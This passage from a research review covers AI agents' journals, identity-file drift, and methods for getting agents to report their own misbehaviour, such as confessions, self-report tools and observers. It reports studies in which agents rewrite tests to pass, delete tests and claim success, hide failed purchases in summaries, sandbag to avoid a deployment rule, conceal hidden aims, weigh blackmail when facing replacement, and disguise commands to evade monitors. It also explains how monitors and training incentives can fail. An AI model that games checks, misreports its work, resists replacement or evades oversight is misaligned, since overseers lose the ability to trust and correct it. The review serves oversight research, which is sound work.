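Developers who keep graders from seeing an agent's reasoning usually still let them read its outputs, including its journal. If an agent keeps a journal during training, a grader that reads it may reward entries that sound orderly and conscientious. A grader that sees only the finished work can also shape the journal, because the agent reads its notes in later sessions and training favours notes that help it score well then. A note about which software version the tests need will help. An admission that the agent skipped two tests helps only if the agent runs them in a later session, and it may lower the score if the agent would have passed without running them.

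Training aimed at a model's other outputs can probably change its journal too. Redwood suggests that models do not distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their output, so training on the output also changes the reasoning. The reviewer of OpenAI's accident thinks this spillover could matter more than the accident did, as could training new models on text from older ones, which may pass on the older models' omissions. A journal is somewhere between private reasoning and a message to the user. In Young's tests, models mentioned hints about three times as often in their reasoning as in their final answers, so it matters a good deal which of the two a journal resembles.

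Supervisors can add to the pressure without meaning to. Suppose a company searches its agents' journals for admitted shortcuts and trains the agents to avoid them. If the training penalises only the shortcuts that agents admit to, agents earn the most reward by no longer admitting what they did, as in the coding example. Choosing the version of an agent whose journal has fewer admissions has the same effect, but more slowly. The company can still use admissions to stop a session, repeat the work or tighten the agent's permissions, as long as it doesn't also use them to train agents or choose between models.

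An agent still has to store a long plan in its notes to carry it from one session to the next, but this helps a supervisor only if the notes are text. Redwood proposes that companies disclose whether agents share memories stored as internal states, which a supervisor could not read as a journal.

Redwood's check for accidental grading should also work on journals. A developer could take a finished training session, replace a candid entry with a bland one, leave everything else unchanged and score the session again. If the score goes up, the training is teaching the agent to leave out candid entries.

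## Simulations of agents that keep journals and identity files

An agent reads its notes and acts on them, so a journal that shows signs of drift may also be causing it. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes an agent that ran for 23 days with a single operator. Its design shows how the loop works:

1. Before each round of work, a program assembles the model's input. This includes an identity file, a summary of the agent's current state and records of similar past cases.
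2. The model does the work.
3. A separate process writes a plain-text reflection on what worked and what failed. It turns the reflection into a diary entry and a case record, which later rounds can retrieve.

By default, the program allows about 8,000 characters for this stored material. If the material exceeds this limit, the program shortens or drops the less important parts but always includes the identity file. An alarming diary entry may therefore never reach the model again.

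The diary is also far less detailed than the log. Over the deployment, the system stored 494 diary entries and 24,035 log entries, or about 49 log entries for each diary entry. It normally overwrites neither, so a supervisor can check a diary entry against the log. Brady reports that the agent diagnosed faults in its own software, but this evidence is anecdotal and comes from one deployment.

Many other systems replace detailed records with summaries, which they later summarise again. Lam and colleagues point out that errors can enter when the agent takes in false information, when it summarises, and when it retrieves the wrong memory.

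Suppose an agent notes that it skipped two tests because a server was down and must run them before release. A summary of that note might mention the skipped tests but omit the reason. A later summary might describe the tests as unreliable, which would make skipping them look like normal practice. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping the reason, the reason has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten rewrites. Lam and colleagues report no measured rate for such losses. They propose checking each new memory for consistency before the agent stores it.

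### Restoring the identity file

The clearest evidence that notes can cause drift still comes from the coding agent that refused far fewer harmful requests after it received strategies from its own earlier work. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, asked whether an agent's old behaviour returns if someone changes its identity file and later restores it.

The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and its original identity file described an agent that reasons carefully and acknowledges uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a concise, decisive agent that adds few caveats. Users then repeatedly rewarded the agent for speed and confidence, and the agent chose which interactions to store in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original file but kept the memories.

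GPT-4.1 judged the agent's answers on five tasks, such as how to handle a suspicious payment:

| Condition | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Decisive style | Match with current identity file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file, no memories | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited file, no memories | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited file and memories | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
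| Original file restored, memories kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

For decisive style, the share of the shift that remained after the restoration is

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The same calculation gives 0.65 for bias towards action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty. A supervisor who read only the restored file would have expected the agent to be careful, when it was actually hasty.

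The experiment was very small, with five tasks and one model family. It relied on an AI judge, and Tallam calls it preliminary. It also had no comparison agent that kept the original file throughout and gathered the same memories. Those memories recorded that users liked fast, confident answers, so the restored agent may have been doing what its users wanted, and the edited file may have had little to do with the remaining shift.

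In a follow-up, Tallam tested two small models from different companies on ten tasks and collected 240 answers. Tallam replaced the judge with a numerical measure of how far each answer's meaning was from that of the answer given with the original file and no memories. After Tallam restored the file, about 78% of the difference remained for one model and 80% for the other.

These figures are hard to interpret. The memory in this test was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam had written, unrelated to decisiveness. GPT-4o-mini's answers were 0.153 from the original when only the identity file had changed, and 0.149 when the file was back to normal but the memory was present. Adding almost any text to the input might have moved the answers about as far. Tallam acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of added text from a lasting influence of the earlier identity.

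### Copying earlier work

Agents may also drift by imitating their own earlier actions. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated stock market like the one described earlier, using four models from 2024. The agent's main goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to maximise profit until its fund reached $5 billion. It then had to sell its high-emission stocks and buy low-emission ones. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted.

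The researchers tested two explanations for the drift. The first was that the agents were losing track of an instruction that was now far back in the text, in which case any text of the same length should have the same effect. But when the researchers replaced the profit phase with one meaningless message of equal length, most of the drift disappeared. The second was that the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier replies. To test this, the researchers kept the messages an agent had received but replaced its own replies and tool use with random text. Agents drifted further from their task when their history contained more of these nonsense replies. This suggests that the second explanation is right, although most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

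They also had models continue each other's work. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own run. Sonnet's purchases drifted only when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Again, most of the differences were not significant on their own. But in the later study by Menon and colleagues, newer models also picked up drift from a weaker agent, which makes the result more believable.

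These agents continued full transcripts rather than reading journals, but journals also show an agent its earlier conduct. This creates a problem for supervisors, who want agents to admit their shortcuts. An agent that reads "skipped the failing tests again" at the start of every session may take it as a warning or as an example to follow. None of these studies tested which is more likely. Until one does, it seems safer to have the agent write such admissions to a separate log that its later sessions don't load.

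### An identity file that nobody loads

An identity file can also stop working while its text stays the same. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigated a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic check-ins, Paul answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else and denying that it could message its user.

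At first, Fraile Navarro suspected that the repetitive check-ins had gradually displaced the persona. But the failure never recurred in 46 attempts to reproduce it this way, including an exact replay of the incident. The cause was a fault in the software around the model. The program sent the identity file when it started a session, but when it resumed one, it sent the conversation history without the identity file.

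With this fault, 37 of 40 test sessions failed in some way, compared with none of the 20 in which the program sent the file every time. One automatic check-in was enough to cause a failure. But after a rich conversation with a person, none of 20 sessions lost the persona on the next turn, even without the file. Sending the file again restored the persona in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it.

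In 13 of the 37 failed sessions, the agent went back to talking normally once the user contradicted it, but this was misleading. In a larger follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 answered as Paul, and the other 17 identified themselves as Claude. All 17 agents that had the file throughout answered as Paul. These counts come from a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the original proved ambiguous, but the original gave a similar result (0 of 18 and 15 of 17).

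For a supervisor, this is one of the more encouraging results about asking agents direct questions. One neutral question exposed the fault even though the conversation looked normal and the file on disk had not changed. But the test included only 17 healthy agents, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 16%. The question also detects a loss of identity rather than misconduct, and an agent that answers as Claude may still do its job properly.

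A log of the exact input sent to the model would have shown that the file was missing before the agent said anything odd. Anyone studying drift also needs this log, because without it a software fault can look like a change in the agent's character.

### Agents that rewrite their own profiles

In the studies described so far, either a researcher or a software fault changed the identity file. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let agents edit their own. They put 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where an agent dies if it runs out of water. The agents ranged from deeply helpful characters to ruthless ones. At each time step, an agent could take one of eight actions, such as moving, trading, talking or attacking.

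Each agent had two profiles listing its values, moral limits, personality and goals. The original profile was fixed, and the current one started as a copy that the agent could revise. Agents wrote down memories and rated the importance of each from 1 to 10. Once the ratings of new memories added up to a threshold (60 in the main study), the agent reflected by rereading both profiles and its most important memories, then deciding whether to revise the current profile.

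Over nine runs of up to 300 steps, agents added 111 moral limits to their profiles. The most common theme was self-deception, with 27 additions (24%). One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The reflection instructions never mentioned self-deception, but they required the agent to compare two versions of itself and decide whether it had changed. A model trained to be honest and helpful might respond by writing about self-deception, however it had behaved. Ng and colleagues say the entries should not count as evidence of self-knowledge.

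The longest example comes from Hale, a water trader who profits from scarcity. In one run, Hale revised its profile five times without completing a trade. It wrote that it had failed to keep to its limits "through *reorganization*, not through clear choice", and later described itself as capable of self-deception. It also coined "search-theater" for appearing to search without searching effectively.

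Hale's entries describe failures that had already happened, and the growing insight in them did not lead to a trade. They read like the work of an agent that has noticed its own drift, and a supervisor might find them useful, but someone who saw only the profile might have concluded that Hale was improving.

Ng and colleagues stress that a changed profile does not show changed behaviour. The simulation did not force agents to respect their stated limits, so researchers could check whether an agent that promised not to make excuses for inaction later acted more. The paper does not report this comparison or establish whether revisions predict later conduct.

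Counting new limits can also overstate moral progress. In one run, the ruthless agents gained nine limits overall, but after the researchers merged near-duplicates and sorted the rest by meaning, the net gain in limits that protected others was one.

### Agents that leave no entry

Hale died before its first reflection in six of the nine runs, so those runs contain no revisions to study. Deaths were common, and in one set of three runs with the same 25 characters, only three agents survived to the end, all in the run where water was easiest to keep. The profiles are therefore mostly evidence about agents that lived long enough to write.

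The same bias could affect a test of whether journals give early warning. Suppose 100 agents go wrong, 40 of them before writing anything, and a monitor flags 48 of the other 60. It has caught 80% of the agents that wrote entries but only 48% of all the agents that went wrong. A fair test has to count the 40 agents without entries as misses.

Timing depends on the reflection threshold as well. In a shorter study of 40 steps, Ng and colleagues tried three thresholds:

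| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile (of 25) | Average time of first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | Step 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 | Step 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 | Step 35.0 |

Each threshold had only one run, but the pattern is what one would expect from the design, since an agent can't revise its profile before it reflects. A high threshold therefore delays any warning the profile might give. Developers could shorten the delay by having agents reflect more often, though this would also give the agents more chances to rewrite their profiles. Recording each profile on a fixed schedule, as Ng and colleagues did in this study, gives a supervisor regular snapshots without prompting extra revisions.

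### Whether the words change first

A journal gives early warning only if it changes before the behaviour does. Arike and colleagues asked the agent what goal it was following at the end of each run in the simulated stock market. In general, models that drifted more also stated a wrong goal more often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hardly drifted, never stated a wrong goal in 240 runs. There were exceptions. For example, after the longest profit phases in runs where nobody pressed the agents to keep chasing profit, GPT-4o drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku but stated a wrong goal less often.

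The agreement between words and actions is encouraging and shows that a drifted agent often describes the goal it has drifted to. But the researchers asked about the goal only after the last trade. They would have had to ask throughout the run to find out whether an agent's description changes before its behaviour does.

A transcript they published shows that an agent's self-reports can differ within a single step, depending on when it writes them. The agent wrote that it would keep to its emissions goal, then planned to spend half its budget on two high-emission stocks and the other half on two low-emission ones "to maintain alignment". It tried to buy all four, but the high-emission stocks were unavailable. It reported the failed purchases straight away, but its closing summary listed only the low-emission purchases and presented them as consistent with its goal.

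Reading the plan would have given a supervisor one step's warning. The closing summary, the part most like a journal entry, hid the attempt.

Long business simulations leave more time between a first mistake and its consequences. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. Each model could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it had a scratchpad and two other stores for notes. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but every model had runs that collapsed.

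Sonnet wrote a long summary each day, including whether the day had been good or bad, but never looked anything up in these summaries. They could have influenced it only while they were still among the last 30,000 tokens. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may still have helped it reason. A supervisor therefore can't assume that an agent's journal guides its behaviour.

Most collapses began when the agent wrongly assumed that an order had arrived because its delivery date had come. It tried to stock the machine, got an error and then made a pointless attempt to fix the problem. In its shortest run, Sonnet was searching for emergency contacts by message 190. At message 245 it announced that the business was closing, and at message 359 it reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

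That leaves 55 messages between the search and the closure, enough for someone to step in. The false belief was also easy to check against the inventory. But these warning signs were picked out after the fact from a spectacular failure. Backlund and Petersson do not report how often agents wrote similar things in runs that went well, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Falling sales would also have raised an alarm, without anyone reading the agent's messages. The models are long out of date, and there are now newer business simulations, such as *CEO-Bench* (2026).

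### A change of tone that comes too early

The way an agent talks about itself can change almost immediately, long before anything goes wrong. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents. They copied each session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the original session.

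An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 according to how much they sounded like a standard assistant, which would usually say that it has no favourites. The measure of drift is

drift gap = average score after meaningless filler − average score after the real session.

The filler was as long as the session text, so length alone can't explain a gap. On one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already there at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Text from an unrelated session produced a similar gap.

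The change seems to be a reaction to having real work in the context rather than a sign that a particular session has gone wrong. A monitor that treated it as a warning would flag many healthy sessions. The size of the change is also uncertain, because five AI judges disagreed about whether the average gap was positive or negative. The gap also varies widely between models. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

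Despite the change in tone, models that had read the real session wrote more accurate tool calls when continuing a coding task than models that had read an unrelated one, probably because the real session gave them the right file names and error messages. In plain chat, however, some models followed formatting instructions less well after a real session.

Ding and colleagues also looked at 169 points where the software had summarised a session to save space. The gap changed by only 0.03 on average. This result is mildly reassuring about summaries, but it concerns tone. A summary could omit an agent's reason for skipping a test without changing how the agent sounds.

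### Scoring a journal as a forecast

None of these studies tested whether journal entries predict later misbehaviour. Ng and colleagues come closest. They hypothesise that agents which describe breaking their limits as justified will later revise more of those limits, but they have not yet tested this. Even that test would show only whether one kind of text predicts another, not whether it predicts behaviour.

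A proper test would save every entry as the agent wrote it and have a monitor score it before anyone looked at what the agent did next. It would also need drifting and normal agents working on the same tasks, and a comparison monitor given only the agent's actions up to the same moment.

Researchers could test whether the journal was also causing the drift by giving some agents their own notes and others a neutral version with the same facts. The neutral version might record that two tests had not run, without calling them unreliable or the decision sensible. If the agents with neutral notes drifted less, the wording of the journal would be part of the cause. Taking the notes away would be a worse test, because an agent without notes might fail for lack of information.

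## Training agents to report their own misbehaviour

Agents often disclose less about their misbehaviour in their reports than in their reasoning. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models small coding tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. Two Claude models never cheated. The other five cheated in 467 of 600 episodes, mostly by rewriting the solution to satisfy the faulty test. In 97% of those episodes they mentioned the conflict in their reasoning, but only 30% of their reports explained it clearly to the user.

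Candour also varies a lot between models. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures rule-breaking by persistent agents, found that Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of 20 violations, while two other models never did. Models that broke the rules more often also tended to admit it less, which makes self-reports least reliable for the models that most need supervision.

If agents can usually identify what they did, developers may be able to train them to report misbehaviour. Researchers published three methods for this between late 2025 and early 2026.

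### Learning from admitted mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes and found that it then admitted secret aims as well. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, has four steps:

1. Write 385 school-level questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one.
2. Turn each question into two short conversations, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly.
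3. End every conversation with the user asking whether the answer was true and the assistant replying honestly.
4. Fine-tune the model on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers.

The researchers then gave the model four long tasks, each with a hidden aim and orders to keep it secret. In one, it arranged travel for conference visitors but had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. After each task, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden aim. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The trained model's answers identified the runs with a hidden aim almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1), and it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of normal runs. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

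Most of the effect disappeared when the model learned only the admissions, with the wrong answers supplied for it. In another variant, the researchers used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong while believing it was right. Training it to call those answers false had little effect on its honesty about hidden aims, but training it to report what it believed restored much of the effect. Example confessions that a developer writes from an action log may therefore teach an agent very little if the agent does not believe them.

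The training did not make the model less likely to pursue its hidden aim. It did make the model less likely to follow a developer's instruction when it conflicted with a user's; it did so 61% of the time, down from 72%. The order to keep the aim secret was a developer's instruction, so some of the model's new openness may come from disobedience, although Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause.

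The model admitted what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. In principle, a supervisor could therefore ask before the agent acts, though the researchers asked only afterwards. The harder problem is that a drifted agent has no secret instruction in its prompt to disclose.

### Confessions with their own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a report, called a confession, that a model writes when prompted after giving its answer. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission. This removes the incentive to stay silent that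 models have when developers penalise admissions.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. These labels could fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations.

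Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating pays. But once the model has cheated, it can easily point to the line of code that does it, and the judge can easily check. Confessing then pays better than denial whenever

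chance that the judge accepts a true confession > chance that the judge accepts a denial.

The argument is weaker for misconduct that the judge would miss or struggle to understand. If a denial succeeds 99% of the time and a complicated true account only 95%, training favours denial. A model could also confess a trivial fault and leave out the serious one.

OpenAI's most relevant experiment for drift used a deliberately weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. During training, the model's behaviour got worse as it learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures. This is encouraging, but the model practised confessing on the same kind of task throughout, and an agent that drifts in use would not have that practice.

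When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had broken an instruction, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. But on a test of sandbagging, the results seemed to get worse. The model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but left out its motive, which is what a supervisor most needs to know about sandbagging. It had answered wrongly to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%.

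### A tool the agent calls while misbehaving

An agent could also report its own misbehaviour during the task, but giving it a tool for doing so does not ensure that it will. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models tools for reporting themselves to an AI or human monitor. The tasks included science questions with a planted hint and requests for advice that could lead the models to stereotype the user. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that a separate judge classed as reportable. Requiring or rewarding reports produced many more, but mostly about minor or harmless cases. The models never reported a case that the judge rated as highly severe.

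Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained the habit directly:

1. They ran agents in 45 invented work environments, with instructions to complete a hidden side task alongside the user's task. After filtering, this gave about 400 pairs of contrasting runs for each model.
2. A labeller who knew the hidden task marked every action that contributed to it.
3. Beside each of these actions, the researchers inserted a call to a tool named report_scheming.
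4. They fine-tuned the model on the edited runs.

They then tested the agents in 15 new environments, where the agents wrote code, administered computer systems or did office work. These runs were about twice as long as the training runs, with medians of 39 to 51 tool calls. The main measure was

undetected success rate = share of attacks that succeed × share of successful attacks that go undetected.

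An agent that completes 60% of its hidden tasks and fails to report 10% of those scores 6%. The table gives the rates with and without the training.

| Model | Without training | With training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% | 78% |

The score could also have fallen because the agents became worse at their hidden tasks. This does not explain GPT-4.1's lower score, because its attacks succeeded about as often after the training as before.

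False alarms on normal runs were close to zero, but when drift is rare, even a small difference in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the share of alarms that are real. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, about 44% of alarms were real at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and about 89% would be real at 0.01%.

The agents' reports also did better than a GPT-4.1 monitor set to flag 5% of normal runs, even when the monitor could read the agent's private reasoning. The monitor missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported. Self-reports had the greatest advantage when each action looked normal on its own, as when an agent hid a backdoor in code or kept choosing expensive flights. The monitor did as well or better when an agent downloaded malware, which looks suspicious to any observer. Lee and colleagues also searched for prompts that would defeat each method. No single method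 withstood all of them, but a combination of self-reports and a monitor held up best.

For comparison, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to ignore hidden instructions. This also reduced undetected attacks, but the model then followed only 4% of legitimate instructions, down from 97%. Teaching an agent to report an act seems to interfere less with its other work than teaching it to avoid the act.

### Whether the report comes in time

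None of the three methods has been shown to warn of an agent's first harmful act. They differ in how soon after the act a supervisor could step in.

| Method | When the report comes | What prompts it | What a supervisor could still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report fine-tuning | After the task, in the tests | A supervisor's question | Later tasks |
| Confessions | After the answer | An automatic request | Later answers |
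| Reporting tool | Alongside each harmful action | The agent's own habit | The remaining actions and later tasks |

Barak and colleagues accept that confessions come after the misbehaviour. A chatbot's confession comes within seconds, but an agent that works all night before giving an answer would not confess until morning, unless the program interrupted it to ask for interim confessions.

A report made during the act can prevent more harm when the misbehaviour takes several steps. An agent that leaks a file may open it, attach it to an email and then send it, so a report made alongside the first action leaves time to stop the last. The program might even block the first harmful action if it checked each message for a report before carrying out the other requests in it. Lee and colleagues measured whether the agents reported their attacks, so their results do not show how much harm such a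 system would prevent.

The tool also adds little overhead, since it needs no separate interview. But it depends on the agent reporting its misbehaviour unprompted, while a direct question puts some pressure on the agent to answer honestly. A supervisor could use both, letting the tool interrupt a session and then asking for a confession at the end to catch anything the agent hadn't reported.

### What the agent has to recognise

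In most of this training, the conversation made the misbehaviour clear, because the model had given a false answer or its instructions described a hidden task. When an agent drifts, the conversation contains no such sign, so the training might have taught the agent only to report that it was given a hidden task.

Lee and colleagues tested this with agents that nobody had told to misbehave. An agent managing a company's email had the goal of serving American interests and discovered that an executive was pushing to replace it. It could blackmail him, leak confidential information or cancel an emergency rescue. Agents trained only on instructed misbehaviour also reported themselves in this test, and undetected attacks became rarer as the number of training pairs rose from 42 to 395. In one run, the agent forwarded confidential information to a competitor and called the reporting tool.

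This is good evidence that the habit extends beyond the training examples. It is weaker evidence about gradual drift, because blackmail is easy to recognise as wrong, while an agent that skips a slow test for the fifth time may not recognise that there is anything to report.

OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Drift could produce the same confusion. For example, if an agent's notes have come to describe certain tests as unreliable, the agent could skip those tests, then list its instructions in a confession and honestly conclude that it had followed them all.

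In Ozer and Nti's results, the agent recognised the conflict between the test and the specification in its reasoning in 97% of the cheating episodes, but called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in only 34%. The 34% figure may be too low, since two of the models showed only summaries of their reasoning. Still, an agent trained to report every departure from the specification might have flagged far more episodes than one trained to report scheming.

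Asking an agent about facts is likely to work better than asking whether it did something wrong. Li and colleagues found that their trained model answered less reliably when asked whether it had done harm than when asked whether it had a hidden objective, partly because overpriced flights are undesirable but not obviously harmful. An agent can answer "Which required tests did you not run?" without disapproving of what it did, but someone has to think of the question first. Barak and colleagues make a similar point about confessions, whose fixed structure may miss problems that nobody knew to ask about.

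Clearer instructions can sometimes prevent the misbehaviour that an agent would otherwise need to report. When Ozer and Nti told their agents to follow the specification, leave the contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes. They also told the agents that reporting a conflict was acceptable, which an agent under pressure to pass every test may otherwise doubt.

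### Results from later in 2026

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are much less capable than the agents companies use now. A more capable agent might recognise its misbehaviour more reliably, but it might also be better at suppressing a report. Researchers have since tried other kinds of training, in one case on a newer model.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) adds a role called an observer to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can draw on the same activations, but its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant. Its questions and answers stay out of the assistant's context, so an admission cannot become an example for the assistant to copy, as it might in a journal.

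The tests covered sycophancy, lying, reward hacking and other misbehaviour in answers the assistant had already given. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.864 for a model trained to be honest in general, 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcript and 0.776 for asking the assistant. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the assistant's weights helps.

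The researchers also trained the observer to predict what the assistant would do before it answered. Early warning needs this ability, but in every test of misbehaviour the observer judged the assistant after it had acted. The evidence is also limited because the assistant answered without written reasoning and the reward-hacking test had only 40 cases. When the observer reasoned before judging, it scored about the same as the outside monitor (0.823 against 0.822).

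Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, used a detachable set of weights as the reporter, like the reporting adapters for fine-tuned models, but had it review individual answers. They tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit a grader's biases and deny doing so. The model never admitted the exploits by itself. With the extra weights, it flagged 96.6% of the answers that contained them and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the clean ones. An ordinary copy of Llama, given no information about the biases, caught 46.1% of the exploits from the text alone.

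Training another model to imitate a secretive one may also reveal the hidden behaviour. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) took 14 models that had a hidden behaviour and had been further trained to deny it, and trained an ordinary model to imitate each one's replies to everyday requests. When asked directly, the secretive models admitted their behaviour in 22% of answers on average, while the imitators did so in 65% at the stage of training when they admitted it most often. The imitators seem to have picked up the behaviour more readily than the concealment.

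Imitation improved candour much less when the original model seemed to have lost awareness of its own behaviour. Confessions have the same limit. Training can make a model more likely to disclose information it has about its behaviour, but may not help if it lacks that information. Imitation can also produce some false admissions. When the original had no hidden behaviour, the imitator still appeared to admit to two of the 14 behaviours in up to 16.5% of answers, mainly because the question put pressure on it to name a goal.

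### Following admissions over time

Reports made after the act can still give early warning of drift if the first acts are minor. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of its sessions in January and 5% in June, and admits 80% of them in both months. Its admissions rise from 8 to 40 per 1,000 sessions. The supervisor sees the trend even though a fifth of the shortcuts go unreported, and can act before the agent does something worse.

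This works only if the agent keeps admitting the same share of its shortcuts. If it took 10 shortcuts in January and admitted 80% of them, then took 50 in June and admitted 16%, the supervisor would count 8 admissions both times and miss the increase. Further training could cause such a decline in reporting, because reporting depends on the same weights as the rest of the agent's behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* raises this possibility for its observer. It also recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

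A supervisor could check for a loss of candour by regularly giving the agent tasks with a known temptation and counting how many of its violations it reports. The supervisor could also keep the reporter separate from the agent. Li and colleagues had their trained model answer questions about work done by the original GPT-4.1, as if the work were its own. The trained model detected hidden aims slightly less well than in its own work and recovered fewer details, but it still did far better than the original model. A saved copy of such a reporter would not change when the agent's weights did, though the agent's notes could still mislead it.

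## Records from agents in use and from incidents

Most of the evidence so far comes from situations researchers set up. Companies also keep transcripts of agents doing ordinary work, and investigators sometimes read them after a serious failure. These transcripts show what agents write when nobody has planted a hint or assigned a secret side task. In one case, they also include enough timestamps to calculate a lead time.

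### How often ordinary sessions go wrong

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched about 8,600 coding sessions for two kinds of misconduct by agents. Overselling is making work look more complete or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion is weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from coding agents at Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. A language model judged each session against a detailed rubric. A case counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight to production.

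| Sessions | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce's own | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

Zhang's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both collections, the figure is about 1.1%. The difference could come from the users, the tasks or the models. Zhang warns against comparing models because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

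This large gap affects how many of a monitor's alarms are correct. The monitor in the opening example caught 80% of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of normal ones. About 61% of its alarms would be correct at the SWE-chat rate of monitor evasion, but about 7% at Transluce's rate of overselling.

In one session, the agent had to update a set of tests. It acknowledged in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests. The reasoning showed that this report was false, but the agent wrote that reasoning after deleting the test, so it gave no warning of the deletion.

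Other agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Because the reasoning came before the act, it could serve as a warning. But an agent could also write "I should not disable the tests" and leave them alone, so the value of the warning depends on how many agents do that.

### Monitoring inside OpenAI

OpenAI routinely reviews its own coding agents' sessions. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system as it was in March, when GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session's reasoning and tool use after the session ended and passed suspicious cases to people. Because this kind of review happens after a session ends, it can give warning only about later sessions.

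OpenAI said at the time that the system covered all but about 0.1% of its internal coding traffic. It had found agents disguising commands to get past monitors, but no sabotage. The monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported independently. This is a fairly weak test, because the comparison leaves out any case that both the employees and the monitor missed.

By July, OpenAI had paused access to the long-running model that got round a security scanner, after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It then built the monitor that can pause a session. OpenAI, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, says it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and it judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The replay shows that the monitor can detect failures OpenAI already knew about,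 which is easier than detecting new ones.

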